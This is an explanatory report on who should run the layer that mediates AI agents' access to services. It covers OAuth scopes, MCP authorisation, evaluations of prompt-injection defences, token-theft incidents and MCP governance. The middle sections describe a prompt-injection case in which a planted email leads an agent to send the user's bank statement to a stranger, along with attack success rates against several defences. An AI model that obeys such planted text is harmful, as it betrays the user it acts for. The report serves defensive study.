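# Who should operate the mediation layer between AI agents and the systems they act on

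## What stands between an AI agent and the systems it acts on

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions in other systems on behalf of a person or an organisation, such as booking trains, answering mail or moving money. Unlike a chatbot that only writes text, an agent depends on the shop, bank or mail service it deals with, and each of these has to decide how to treat a visitor that is not itself a customer but may be acting for one. The mediation layer is all the machinery between the agent and these systems that handles this decision. It identifies the agent, checks its permissions, passes on or refuses its requests, records them and can cut off its access. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares training a model to behave well with training drivers, and this external machinery with traffic lights and speed cameras.

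The candidates to run the mediation layer are the companies whose systems agents act on, bodies that work to rules set by a regulator, and a larger number of separate operators that share an open standard. The choice matters because an operator (the organisation that runs some part of the layer) can let one company's agent through and block another's, and it may see much of what people's agents do. Parts of the layer already exist, most of them built earlier for ordinary apps.

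### Buying a train ticket

Suppose a traveller asks her agent for a Friday morning train from Paris to Lyon, and asks it to add the journey to her Google Calendar.

The agent first has to find a ticket seller. Companies that offer agents keep directories of connected services. These directories are a simple kind of registry, which is a list that others consult to decide what to trust or connect to. The French ticket seller SNCF Connect launched an app inside ChatGPT in April 2026. According to SNCF Connect & Tech's *SNCF Connect launches its app on ChatGPT* (2026), a user can search in ordinary language for a one-way journey for one passenger and compare the fares, but SNCF Connect still handles the purchase. Travolution's *Eurostar is full steam ahead as it becomes first rail operator* describes a similar Eurostar app, which finds the train and then sends the traveller to eurostar.com to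 book and pay.

A place in the directory does not guarantee business either. For *The Hidden Hurdle in AI Travel Planning* (2026), the travel-trade publication Skift connected the Booking.com, Expedia and Viator apps to ChatGPT. ChatGPT first answered that it could not use them, and used them only after more prompting. Claude used its connected travel apps with little friction. This was a small test at one moment, but it shows that travel companies do not control whether an assistant uses their apps.

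When an agent arrives at a website, the site's operator would like to know which agent it is and whom it is acting for. Chan and colleagues use the term identity binding for authenticating a person or company and linking that identity to the agent or its actions. The identity need not be public, as long as the right people can find it when something goes wrong. Current systems fall well short of this. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 21 have no documented practice of disclosing that they are AI, and only seven publish the stable names and network addresses that a site could use to recognise them. One, ChatGPT Agent, signs its requests cryptographically, so a site can check the signature against a published key.

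An agent that gives its name without proving it can be refused more often than an unknown bot. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested pages from the 10,000 most popular websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, then again with only the declared name changed, to "ChatGPT-User". The sites refused the self-declared agent 21% of the time and gave it an altered page another 5% of the time. Only 5.7% of sites refused an unknown bot. A genuine fetcher, calling from its company's published addresses, received 77% of the pages that had been refused to a copy using the same name. Chen and colleagues also found that a few intermediaries set these refusals, and that 88% of the refusals of such fetchers did not appear in robots.txt, the file in which a site states its policy on automated visitors. Companies that carry and filter traffic for many websites therefore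 already operate the part of the layer that identifies agents, and few of the people whose agents they turn away could name them.

### How OAuth lends out part of an account

The calendar half of the errand uses OAuth, a standard that lets a person give software limited access to an account without sharing the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, describes four parties. Here the traveller is the "resource owner", her agent is the "client", Google Calendar is the "resource server", and a separate Google service, the "authorization server", issues the credentials.

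The agent's maker registers with Google in advance. When the agent needs the calendar, it sends the traveller to a Google page with a list of the scopes it wants. A scope is a named permission, such as permission to read mail but not to send it. She logs in at Google, so the agent never handles her password, and a consent screen shows her what the agent is requesting. Google words one of its calendar scopes "View and edit events on all your calendars." If she agrees, Google issues an access token, a credential that lets software make certain requests for a limited time. The agent attaches the token to its request, Google Calendar checks it, and the Friday train is added to her calendar. Google explains that the same token would not give access to her contacts. The token also expires, though the agent may hold a second credential, a refresh token, that it can use to get new access tokens.

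She has given the agent limited, revocable authority to use her own access, which is called a delegation. She can revoke it by removing the agent from the list of linked apps in her Google account. This stops only future access, and Google warns that she may have to ask the app's developer to delete any data the app has already copied.

OAuth can give an agent far more access than its task requires. The traveller wanted one event added, but the scope above covers every event on every calendar, and a narrower one that Google offers still lets the software create, change and delete any event on the calendars she owns. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) attributes the problem to OAuth's design, in which a scope permits a type of operation regardless of the task, and anyone who obtains a typical token can use it. A survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), finds similarly coarse scopes in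 the newer protocols written for agents. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that OAuth assumes a person who consents on the spot and a single step from one piece of software to one service, whereas agents can act hours later and pass work along a chain. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes separate tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation between them, so that a service could verify who sent what, with which limits and until when. Finer tokens would help limit excess permission but would not stop prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text planted in what it reads for instructions.

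OAuth carries the user's approval, but *Overlaying Governance* (2026) points out that the resource server still decides whether to allow each request. Google Calendar, for example, can refuse a request that carries a valid token. Even if others run parts of the layer, the service receiving the request makes the final decision unless some rule takes that power away.

Suppose the agent books the wrong Friday. The traveller needs a record of what she asked for, what the agent sent and what the ticket seller received, and those records probably sit in separate logs kept by companies with a stake in the outcome. OAuth does not deal with disputes. Chan and colleagues propose incident-reporting channels and "rollbacks", which void or undo what an agent did. They add that a rollback mechanism does not determine when a decision should be undone, so someone has to make that judgment.

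### Passwords and borrowed browsers

The traveller could instead have typed her password into the agent, but Hardt lists several problems with this. The software has to store the password, typically in readable form, and it gets far more access than the job needs. She cannot revoke one app's access without changing the password, which locks out all the others too. A break-in at any one of the apps exposes everything the password protects.

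Or she could let the agent use her own browser, where she is already logged in. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this, including direct control of the browser, plug-ins, and the cookies that keep a person logged in. The agent can then complete the purchase, which the rail companies' own apps don't let it do, but she loses most of what OAuth provides. The service shows no consent screen and sets no scope, so the agent can do whatever she can do unless its maker adds limits. The site's log records the agent's actions as hers. To cut the agent off, she has to end the session or take back control of the browser.

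The courts are now considering whether she has a right to do this over the site's objection. Pattison and colleagues observe that an agent with valid credentials and no identifying marks looks just like a malicious bot, and that each new defence by websites has led to a new way around it. This limits what any operator can achieve by refusing access. If the official route is too restrictive, some agents will use the browser instead, where nobody can tell whose they are.

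### Four roles

Running the layer involves four jobs. The first is writing the rules, which cover the message formats, the list of scopes and the conditions of access. The second is deciding which agents and companies may take part. The third is running the broker, the service that performs some or all of the layer's work from day to day. The fourth is hearing appeals when an agent's maker disputes a refusal or a user disputes a charge.

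A single company can hold nearly all of these, as Google does with Google Calendar. The Internet Engineering Task Force wrote OAuth, but Google wrote the list of calendar scopes and the policy on what apps may do with the data. Google's *Sensitive scope verification* requires the company to review an app before any Google account can grant it a "sensitive" permission, such as reading calendar events. The developer must justify each scope, explain why a narrower one would not be enough, and send a video of the app in use. The process can take up to ten days. For "restricted" permissions, which give access to more of an account, *Restricted scope verification* also requires a security assessment by a Google-approved assessor at least every twelve months if the data can pass through the developer's servers. Google also runs the server that issues the tokens, and a developer whose app fails the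 automated check of its name and branding can ask Google for a manual review.

So the traveller must consent, but outside exceptions such as personal and test use, she cannot give her agent access that Google has not cleared it to request. There is a decent case for this review, because calendars hold private information, people click through consent screens, and a reviewer who insists on the narrowest scope protects them. OAuth is a fully open standard and anyone may build an OAuth server, but Google still decides whose tokens Google Calendar will accept. Hardt deliberately leaves open whether the authorization server is the same machine as the resource server or a separate entity, and allows one authorization server to serve many services. An open standard specifies the form of the messages, but not who may send them, who must answer them, or who pays for the machines.

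With the roles apart, the three models are easier to define.

| Role | Platform-owned | Regulator-specified | Open-standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the rules | The platform | A regulator, or an industry body under its direction | A standards body in which many firms take part |
| Admits participants | The platform | The regulator, or a body it recognises | Each operator for itself, unless they agree on a shared check |
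| Runs the broker | The platform | Platforms or independent firms, bound by the rules | Anyone who implements the standard |
| Hears appeals | The platform | The regulator, an ombudsman or a court | Nobody in particular |

Real arrangements combine features from more than one column. Google Calendar, for example, takes its message formats from the third column and nearly everything else from the first. The open-standard model is weakest in the bottom right cell and, to a lesser degree, in the admission cell, because a standards body can publish a document and then do nothing more.

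*Delegation Rights* (2026) gives a reason to care who controls admission. If a platform can veto any agent at will, users and agent companies will invest too little, because the platform can withdraw access after they have spent their money. If users have an unconditional right to send agents, the agents' makers may neglect risks that fall on the platform or on third parties. As a compromise, the paper proposes protecting agents that meet a verifiable standard of authorisation, revocability, auditability and accountability, and letting platforms refuse the rest. This relies on certification, a check by a recognised body that an agent or its provider meets published requirements. The compromise is attractive, and the question becomes who does the certifying.

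### Which platform?

People use "platform" loosely for three kinds of business. A host platform is the service an agent acts on, such as a shop, a bank or a calendar. A device platform is the operating system an agent runs on, such as Android or iOS. An agent provider is the company that builds or offers the agent, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT. Google is all three. Each kind of business would have a different reason to run the mediation layer badly.

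Host platforms can have legitimate reasons to turn agents away. Pattison and colleagues accept server load, fraud, the privacy of third parties and the prevention of unlawful conduct, and report hearing from platforms that an agent answering one query may cause twenty times the traffic of a human user. But a host may also earn money from advertisements that agents don't look at, or from customers who stay because leaving is inconvenient, and it can cite security to protect either source of income. Pattison and colleagues want each restriction to serve its stated aim, to be the mildest that would work, and to do more good than harm. A host that runs the mediation layer judges its own restrictions by that test. It may also have its own agent to promote, which raises the risk of self-preferencing, where an operator gives its own products better access, placement or terms than rivals' products.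 For example, a rail company would be self-preferencing if it let its own assistant complete purchases but stopped every outside agent at the search results.

The device platform has power because it sits underneath all the apps. It controls which assistant a phone offers first and which assistants may look across several apps at once. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service*, argue that agents belong on the user's own device, but concede that whoever ships the agent there can shape its defaults and decide which services it finds. Two of them work at Huawei, which makes phones, so the concession is somewhat more credible. If a device platform operated the mediation layer, it would decide how much of the phone to open to competitors of its own assistant.

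Agent providers also stand to gain from steering, even though the agent is supposed to work for the user. Zhang and colleagues expect agents and services to need a way to share revenue, and a provider paid by one ticket seller has a reason to overlook another. Skift's test shows that a provider's software can pass over a connected service, though it gives no evidence that anyone intended this. An agent provider that ran the layer would also be vouching for its own product, and it would hold the log in the dispute over the wrong Friday.

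Handing the job to a regulator or an independent body removes these interests but risks capture, in which the rule-maker comes to serve the firms it governs rather than the users it is meant to protect. For example, a committee that certifies ticket-buying agents might draw its experts from the largest agent providers and adopt an audit so expensive that only those providers can pass it. Each requirement might sound prudent, yet after two years travellers could have only three agents to choose from. Standards bodies run the same risk, because the firms with the most at stake can afford to send the most people to the meetings.

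## How the Model Context Protocol grants permission, and what permission cannot prevent

The traveller's agent reached Google Calendar through a connection built for that one service. A developer whose agent must work with fifty services would have to build fifty such connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) offers a common format instead. Anthropic, which makes Claude, introduced it in November 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data.

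*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The host application is the program the user talks to, such as Claude Desktop. It is different from the host platform, which is the shop or mail service the agent acts on. A client inside the host application manages the connection to a server, which offers tools. A tool is a single operation, such as searching mail or sending it. The AI model chooses a tool, the client sends the request, and the server carries it out, often by calling another service.

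Some servers run on the user's computer. Others are remote and may belong to the host platform or an outside firm. A remote server can check permissions and pass on or refuse requests, so whoever runs it operates part of the mediation layer.

### One tool call from start to finish

The original protocol set no authentication requirements for remote servers. Its developers added OAuth in March 2025 and have revised how the protocol uses it three times since. As of December 2026, the latest version dates from 28 July.

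Suppose the traveller, back from Lyon, asks her agent to find the trip's receipts in her mail and send them to her accountant. Her mail company runs a remote MCP server that the agent has never used. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how the agent gets in:

1. The client sends the server a request without a token. The server refuses it with the code 401, "Unauthorized", and gives the address of a file about itself. It should also list the scopes the request needs.
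2. The client fetches the file, which must name at least one authorization server, and looks up how that authorization server works.
3. The client obtains an identifier. In the method the protocol now prefers, the identifier is a web address where the client's maker has published a description of it.
4. The client opens the traveller's browser at the authorization server. She logs in and consents, and the browser brings back a one-time code.
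5. The client checks which authorization server the code came from, when the reply names one, and exchanges the code for an access token. It must also present a secret that it created before step 4, so that a thief who intercepts the code alone cannot use it.

With the token attached, the client can request the list of tools, and the model picks the one that searches mail. A short sample request in Composio's *The MCP 2026-07-28 Update* calls a tool named "search" with the query "otters" and identifies the client as "my-app". According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it, so there is no opening handshake and no session to track. The server checks the token and returns the matching messages with the label "complete". If it needs more information from the user, it returns "input_required" instead, and the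 client repeats the request with the answer.

The token works at only one server. In steps 4 and 5 the client has to name the server it wants to use, and that server must reject any token not issued for it. Without this rule, a malicious recipe server that the traveller had once connected could take the token her client sent it and try to use it to access her mail. However, this binding depends on the authorization server, and not all of them support it.

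For the same reason, a server may not pass the client's token to a service behind it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the server to get a separate token from that service's own authorization server. Zhou and colleagues found that 81 of the 119 servers they examined closely act as go-betweens for another service.

Perhaps the traveller at first allowed the agent only to read her mail. When it tries to send the receipts, the server returns a 403 error that names the missing scope. The client then requests a new token, the traveller can approve the added scope, and the client tries again. Starting with few permissions is sensible, but they tend to accumulate as the agent is used, because the client is supposed to request its old scopes along with the new one to avoid losing them. This exchange has no step that removes permissions when the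 errand is over.

Like OAuth, the protocol does not specify who runs the authorization server, and the MCP server's operator chooses which one to name. An optional extension lets an employer grant staff access to MCP servers centrally, through its existing login system, so the employer makes the decision that each user would otherwise make at a consent screen.

### Servers in practice

Authorisation is optional in the protocol, and many servers leave it out. Zhou and colleagues used two search engines that index internet-connected machines to collect 28,715 candidate addresses, and confirmed with a test message that 7,973 were live remote MCP servers. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools to anyone, with no authentication. Most of the open servers they sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records that a company had meant to keep internal.

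They then tested the OAuth process on 119 servers with automated probes and manual checks, and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The most common type was accepting new clients with too few checks, which 96.6% of the servers did. This can let a malicious program pass for a familiar one. The 119 are not a fair sample of the 2,428 servers that used OAuth, because the researchers tested only servers that let clients register automatically and had to leave out 316 behind corporate access controls, which were perhaps better defended. The July revision also discourages this kind of automatic registration. Even so, publishing good rules has clearly not been enough to make operators follow them.

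A careful operator can still be exposed to a flaw in software that someone else wrote. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reported a fault in the protocol's official Python library, which developers use to avoid writing the login steps themselves. A malicious server could redirect the login exchange and steal the credentials. The maintainers have fixed the fault, but each affected program remains vulnerable until its developer installs the new version, no matter who operates the program.

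### A theft in which every request is authorised

Now suppose the mail server has no flaws. The traveller has allowed her agent to read and send mail, as the errand requires. While looking for receipts, the agent opens a message from a stranger containing an instruction for any assistant reading it to forward her latest bank statement to an outside address. The agent follows the instruction. The server checks the agent's token, which is genuine, unexpired, issued for this server and valid for sending mail. It then sends the statement and logs an authorised message from the traveller's agent.

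This is called prompt injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a visitor types into a website runs as a database command. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of a query before any outside text goes in. But ordinary language has no grammar that separates commands from data. The model receives the traveller's request and the stranger's message as one stream of text, and it has been trained to follow instructions.

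The agent has also become a confused deputy, the computer security term for a program that holds one party's authority and uses it on behalf of another party who lacks it. The stranger could not read the traveller's mail or send anything in her name, but her agent could do both.

MCP's own documents use the term more narrowly, for a server that connects many clients to a service behind it under a single identity. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how a malicious client can exploit the user's earlier consent to such a server to gain access without asking her. To prevent this, the server should obtain her consent for each new client. An operator can do this because it can record and look up whether she consented to a particular client. The bank statement is a harder case because she did consent to this client and to its sending mail.

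*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives a condition that helps show what went wrong. In simplified form, let P be the set of actions the user approved and E the set that the controls allow. The controls preserve her approval only if E ⊆ P, meaning they allow nothing she did not approve. Here P contains one action, sending the Lyon receipts to the accountant, while E contains sending any message to anyone. This gap can arise even if the host application understood her perfectly. It may record the right recipient and attachments, then request a credential that can specify only "send mail". The mail server validates that credential correctly but cannot recover the lost limits.

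So a broker can verify who is calling, whether the user granted access, whether the grant is still in force and whether it covers this type of operation. These checks do not show whether the user wants this particular message sent. To judge that, the broker needs to know where the idea of sending it came from. The survey points out that an agent may use a trusted directory to find an approved recipient's address, but if a document tells the agent to copy in somebody else, its author is proposing a new disclosure that he or she has no right to approve. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *MetaPI*, using a job application. A candidate may claim in her résumé that she is an expert in AI security, but she may not use it to instruct the recruiter's agent to hire her or to announce that the personnel department has approved.

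Applying such a test requires the text the agent read and some idea of who wrote it. The host application has the text, but it leaves the decision to a model that the text may have misled. The mail server receives only the finished request, so the text cannot mislead it, but it also lacks the information needed to apply the test. The problem is therefore hard to solve from either side, whichever organisation runs the server.

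### Narrower permissions

If nobody can reliably stop an agent from being misled, the next best thing is to limit what a misled agent can do. One method is for an agent that delegates part of a task to pass on a credential with fewer permissions than its own. Cryptography prevents the second agent from adding any back. An assistant that only sorts receipts then could not send mail, no matter what it read.

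Even when each agent's credentials are narrow, several agents together can exceed what the user authorised. The survey describes a user who authorises the purchase of one item, and an agent that delegates the job to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, and the user ends up with two items. A retry after a lost reply can also cause a duplicate purchase. Preventing duplicates requires a shared record in which an agent reserves the item before buying it, and some operator has to keep that record accurate and available to every agent on the task.

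In their November 2026 roadmap, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) acknowledge that its authorisation still "assumes a person with a browser at consent time". They want an agent that starts another to give it less authority than its own, and they want to replace the pasted keys and long-lived credentials that many servers now rely on. They are aiming for the next release on 30 March 2027, though they describe the plans as current thinking, not commitments.

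*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposed a more complete design in January 2025, with separate tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation. Tobin South and colleagues build it on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that tells a service who the user is. The user logs in with an identity provider, registers her agent there and signs the delegation token, which refers to the other two. This token can also include an address for logs and a location where a service should check whether she has withdrawn permission. A service can rely on the tokens only if it trusts the identity provider.

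For the traveller, the benefit depends on what she puts in the token. If she lists the accountant as the only permitted recipient, the mail server can refuse to send her bank statement to anyone else. An instruction like "send the receipts to whoever needs them" leaves the server unable, as before, to tell which recipients she has permitted.

South and colleagues are wary of permissions written in ordinary language for this reason. They would base security on a machine-readable list of resources the agent may use, since a list of folders is easier to enforce than a description of a task. A language model could draft the list from the user's own words, and the user would correct and approve it. But such lists grow long and differ between services. The arrangement also lets a central identity provider see a person's dealings with many services. South and colleagues discuss an alternative in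 which the user shows each service only the facts it needs, though this requires more engineering work.

### Asking the user

An approval can also cover a single transaction. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a scheme in which the user approves an exact operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials carries out only that operation. *Provable Authority* (2026) extends the idea to organisations. Before an agent acts, the paper's protocol checks the agent's authority against the organisation's current records, reserves an amount within both a per-transaction and a total limit, and only then issues a single-use credential. Payment companies are building similar schemes that use signed instructions.

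A single-use credential would have stopped the bank statement from being sent, because the traveller would have approved one message to her accountant and the credential would not have worked for any other. It helps less when the hostile text alters the transaction she is approving. Wang and colleagues distinguish attacks that add an extra action from attacks that alter one the agent was already going to take, such as changing the amount of an expected payment. The second kind succeeded more often in their tests. If a message persuades the agent that the accountant has a new address, the traveller will see the request she expects, to send the Lyon receipts, and will have to notice that the address is wrong.

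Frequent requests make this less likely. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people approve whatever appears in front of them. Asking only about risky actions reduces the number of interruptions, but then something has to decide which actions are risky. MCP lets a server label its tools with descriptions such as read-only or destructive, and a host application could ask for confirmation only before using the destructive ones. But servers label their own tools, so the labels are least reliable where the danger is greatest. Sending mail is also a problem, because it destroys nothing and so would not trigger a confirmation, yet it happens so often that asking every time would cause prompt fatigue.

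### Controlling where data can go

Other defences try to stop outside text from influencing an agent's decisions. CaMeL, a research system, plans the task from the user's request and handles outside material separately. It records where each piece of data came from and checks its rules before every tool call. With suitable rules, the traveller's agent could read the stranger's message but could not send a bank statement to an address taken from it.

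Wang and colleagues tested CaMeL and seven other defences. They took tasks from three existing collections, which cover personal-assistant work in simulated apps (AppWorld), customer service (VitaBench) and command-line computing (Terminal-Bench). Their software generated 183 attacks on 107 of the tasks, and an attacking model then revised each hostile text for up to twelve rounds in response to what the agent did. An attack counted as a success if the agent requested the harmful action, even if the action did not go through. The table gives five of the AppWorld results for an agent running on DeepSeek's V4 Flash.

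| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when not under attack | Text processed, relative to no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 50.0% | 82.5% | 1.0× |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text so that the model can recognise it | 25.0% | 80.4% | 1.09× |
| PromptArmor | Uses a model to find and remove hostile text | 35.4% | 78.0% | 1.19× |
| DRIFT | Limits the agent's tools and their inputs, and updates the limits as it works | 22.9% | 70.5% | 1.82× |
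| CaMeL | Separates planning from outside data and tracks where data came from | 0.0% | 33.7% | 2.31× |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent completed fewer than half as many tasks as it did without a defense. On Terminal-Bench, CaMeL also stopped every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Wang and colleagues had difficulty delivering the hostile text under CaMeL, so these results may overstate how well it protects the agent. Spotlighting barely reduced task completion but let through a quarter of the attacks, which is a lot for an agent that can send bank statements. Changing the model helped only somewhat, since more than 20% of attacks still succeeded against even the most resistant models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

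These numbers look far worse than earlier ones. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of tasks on an older test, against 84% for an undefended agent. AppWorld's tasks run across several apps, and an agent may often need to read something before it knows what to do next, which is difficult for a system that plans without reading. The results also depend on the attacks used. Narisetty and colleagues point out that many defences that train the model or filter its input were reported to stop almost all attacks until researchers let the attackers adapt to them. In one such study, the attackers' success rate rose above 90% against most of the twelve defences tested.

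They are more hopeful about fixed rules outside the model, and tested one such system, Progent, which checks each tool call against written limits. With a small open model, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they designed specifically against Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. They note that this was one small test with a weak model and a single style of attack. Such rules also require treating some input as trusted, usually whatever the user types, so if a user pastes a hostile paragraph into her own request, it is treated as trusted too.

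A broker could do some of this work. Progent can sit between an agent and its tools without any change to the agent, and a broker in that position could enforce a rule such as "send attachments only to people in the address book". CaMeL, however, has to be part of the agent because it tracks each piece of data from the moment the agent reads it. An outside operator could require a system like CaMeL, but would have to trust the agent provider's assurance that it was running or find a way to inspect it.

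### What depends on the operator

A broker that checks only identity and permission will let through a valid request produced by prompt injection, no matter who operates the broker. Changing the operator also won't fix a flaw in a shared library or clarify a vague scope such as "send mail", unless the new operator also writes the code or the list of scopes. The choice of operator does determine how fast someone cuts off a compromised agent, who keeps the evidence, how much abuse anyone can see, and how much an attacker gains by breaking into the broker.

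The best evidence on how quickly access can be revoked comes from ordinary business software. In June 2026 an intruder broke into Klue, whose software connects to its customers' Salesforce accounts, where they keep their sales records. According to NHIMG, a group that tracks failures of software credentials, the intruder collected Salesforce tokens from Klue on 11 June. Salesforce notified Klue on 12 June, and Klue revoked the tokens that morning. The intruder had got in with a credential that Klue issued for a trial in 2022 and never cancelled. Klue acted quickly once notified, but it had left an unused credential active for about four years, and no protocol would have cancelled it for Klue.

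Revoking a token blocks only future requests. Even fast revocation may not cancel a request that a service has already accepted, and it cannot recall a bank statement already emailed to a stranger. An operator that can pause a suspicious request before it takes effect therefore has an advantage over one that can only revoke the token afterwards.

Salesforce's security teams had noticed unusual activity in the app's connection, according to a company statement that Martin reported for the news site Salesforce Ben. A host platform is well placed to notice such activity because it can compare an app's behaviour with that of every other app using its accounts, but it cannot see what the app is doing elsewhere. An independent broker that connected agents to many services could spot an agent misbehaving at several of them at once, though it would also hold a detailed record of what its users' agents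 did for them. Neither the platform nor the broker would be certain to detect misuse. Trend Micro, a security company, wrote after another theft of tokens in 2026 that intruders who use an app's legitimate permissions rarely set off standard alarms.

Who holds the logs matters most when the operator is at fault. The July version of MCP drops its own logging feature for new software and recommends OpenTelemetry, a general standard for recording what programs do. It also describes how to attach identifiers that can link records of the same request on different machines. This would help the traveller reconstruct what happened to her bank statement, if the companies holding the records agreed to show them to her. Those companies may be slow to do so. In the break-in that Trend Micro examined, at the web-hosting company Vercel, at least one customer's account suggests that stolen credentials had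 been flagged as leaked nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach.

The damage from a break-in grows with the number of tokens stored in one place. Composio, which connects agents to outside accounts, disclosed in May 2026 that an intruder had entered some of its internal systems. *Composio Security Incident*, a notice from Composio's customer Hyperagent, reports that the breach affected the GitHub tokens of a small number of Hyperagent's users, although nobody had broken into Hyperagent itself. Hackread's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Hits Customer Data* describes a larger case from August 2025, in which thieves used tokens from one sales product, Salesloft Drift, to copy data from more than 700 Salesforce accounts.

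Many small operators would each hold less for an attacker to steal, but they may also be easier to break into. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes how an attacker found a flaw in the MCP server of Mittwald, a German web host, read the session tokens of customers who used it, and compromised 56 of their projects. That is far fewer than 700, but Zhou and colleagues found thousands of servers with no authentication. MCP's maintainers plan to add tokens that a thief could not use without also having a secret key. This would help most where the key stays on the user's device, because a broker that stored the tokens and keys together could lose both in the same break-in.

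## Who governs the Model Context Protocol and runs its registries

Eight people will vote on whether MCP adopts those tokens, and four of them work at Anthropic. Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, recalled in the founding announcement of the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) that the protocol began as an internal project to solve a problem Anthropic's teams had. Anthropic gave the protocol to the foundation on 9 December 2025, about a year after publishing it.

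Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) describes the Agentic AI Foundation as a "directed fund" of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that also looks after the Linux kernel. The Linux Foundation provides the fund's legal home, and a board of mostly large member companies decides how to spend its money. Anthropic, OpenAI and Block, the company behind Square and Cash App, co-founded the fund with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. Anthropic donated the protocol, and Block and OpenAI each donated a project.

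At the time, Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers and over 97 million downloads a month of the official Python and TypeScript libraries. By July 2026, the Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026) put downloads at nearly half a billion a month across the main official libraries, which now cover more languages. Downloads are a poor guide to the number of users, since a company's build system may fetch the same library many times a day. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' tool calls in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, but doesn't give the January number. More tellingly, Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring other software, reports that agents now make nearly 20% of its customers' interactive queries each month. With this much built on one protocol, a company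 that dislikes its direction can't easily leave, so it matters who sets that direction.

### What membership buys

| Body | Who sits on it | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Governing Board | One seat for each of eight Platinum members, and one that the Gold members share | The foundation's budget, recruitment of members, approval of new projects |
| Technical Committee | One person from each Platinum member | Entry requirements for new projects, and review of applications |
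| MCP's Core Maintainers | Eight individuals, including the two Lead Maintainers | Changes to the MCP specification |
| MCP's Lead Maintainers | Two individuals, both at Anthropic | Vetoes, and who becomes a Core Maintainer |

Only Platinum and Gold dues buy representation on the Agentic AI Foundation's board. According to the foundation's membership page, a company that already belongs to the Linux Foundation pays $350,000 for Platinum membership, which guarantees a board seat. The foundation allows only eight Platinum members, and the founders and their first supporters took all eight places. Gold membership costs $200,000 and gives a company a vote on who fills the shared seat, which Zhong Wu of Shopify now holds. Silver dues range from $5,000 to $75,000, depending on company size. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can join free, but they get no vote or seat.

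At the listed prices, the 18 Gold members named in the founding announcement would pay a total of $3.6 million and the eight Platinum members $2.8 million, but the Gold members have one seat and the Platinum members have eight. Membership had grown to 190 organisations by May, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026). So the foundation doesn't depend on the largest companies for most of its dues, but those companies have nearly all the votes on how to spend them.

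These votes do not decide changes to the protocol. According to the Model Context Protocol's announcement of the donation, each project has "full autonomy" over its technical direction. A Platinum member that wants to change MCP has to persuade the maintainers, like anyone else.

### How a change gets into the protocol

Suppose a small mail company wants MCP to let a token specify the people an agent may write to, which would have kept the traveller's bank statement from the stranger. One of its engineers writes a Specification Enhancement Proposal. The Model Context Protocol's governance announcement (2025) introduced a process that lets anyone submit one, whether or not their company belongs to the foundation. The engineer posts the proposal on GitHub, where the project keeps its code, and looks for a maintainer to sponsor it.

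The leaders of the relevant working group can close the proposal if it doesn't fit the project's roadmap. They must record their reasons, and the engineer can appeal to the Model Context Protocol's Core Maintainers. The Core Maintainers also draw up the roadmap, with help from the working groups, so the people who hear the appeal helped write the document the proposal was judged against. If the proposal gets past this stage, the Core Maintainers discuss it and vote on it at one of their fortnightly meetings. The Lead Maintainers can still veto the result, though under the protocol's governance rules they are expected to explain their decision publicly.

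Everyone in this process takes part as an individual. No company has a reserved place, and the reason given in the project's founding governance proposal is to "prevent capture by any single organization".

A prospective maintainer must also have shown that they can put the Model Context Protocol's interests above an employer's. This requirement is sensible but hard to check, because an engineer may sincerely believe that what suits the employer is also good engineering. Maintainer roles belong to individuals, so a company can gain a vote by hiring a maintainer.

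### Anthropic's remaining control

The two Lead Maintainers are David Soria Parra, who co-invented MCP, and Den Delimarsky. The project calls the role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", an old joke among open-source programmers. Lead Maintainers appoint and remove Core Maintainers, administer all the project's infrastructure, and have no term limit.

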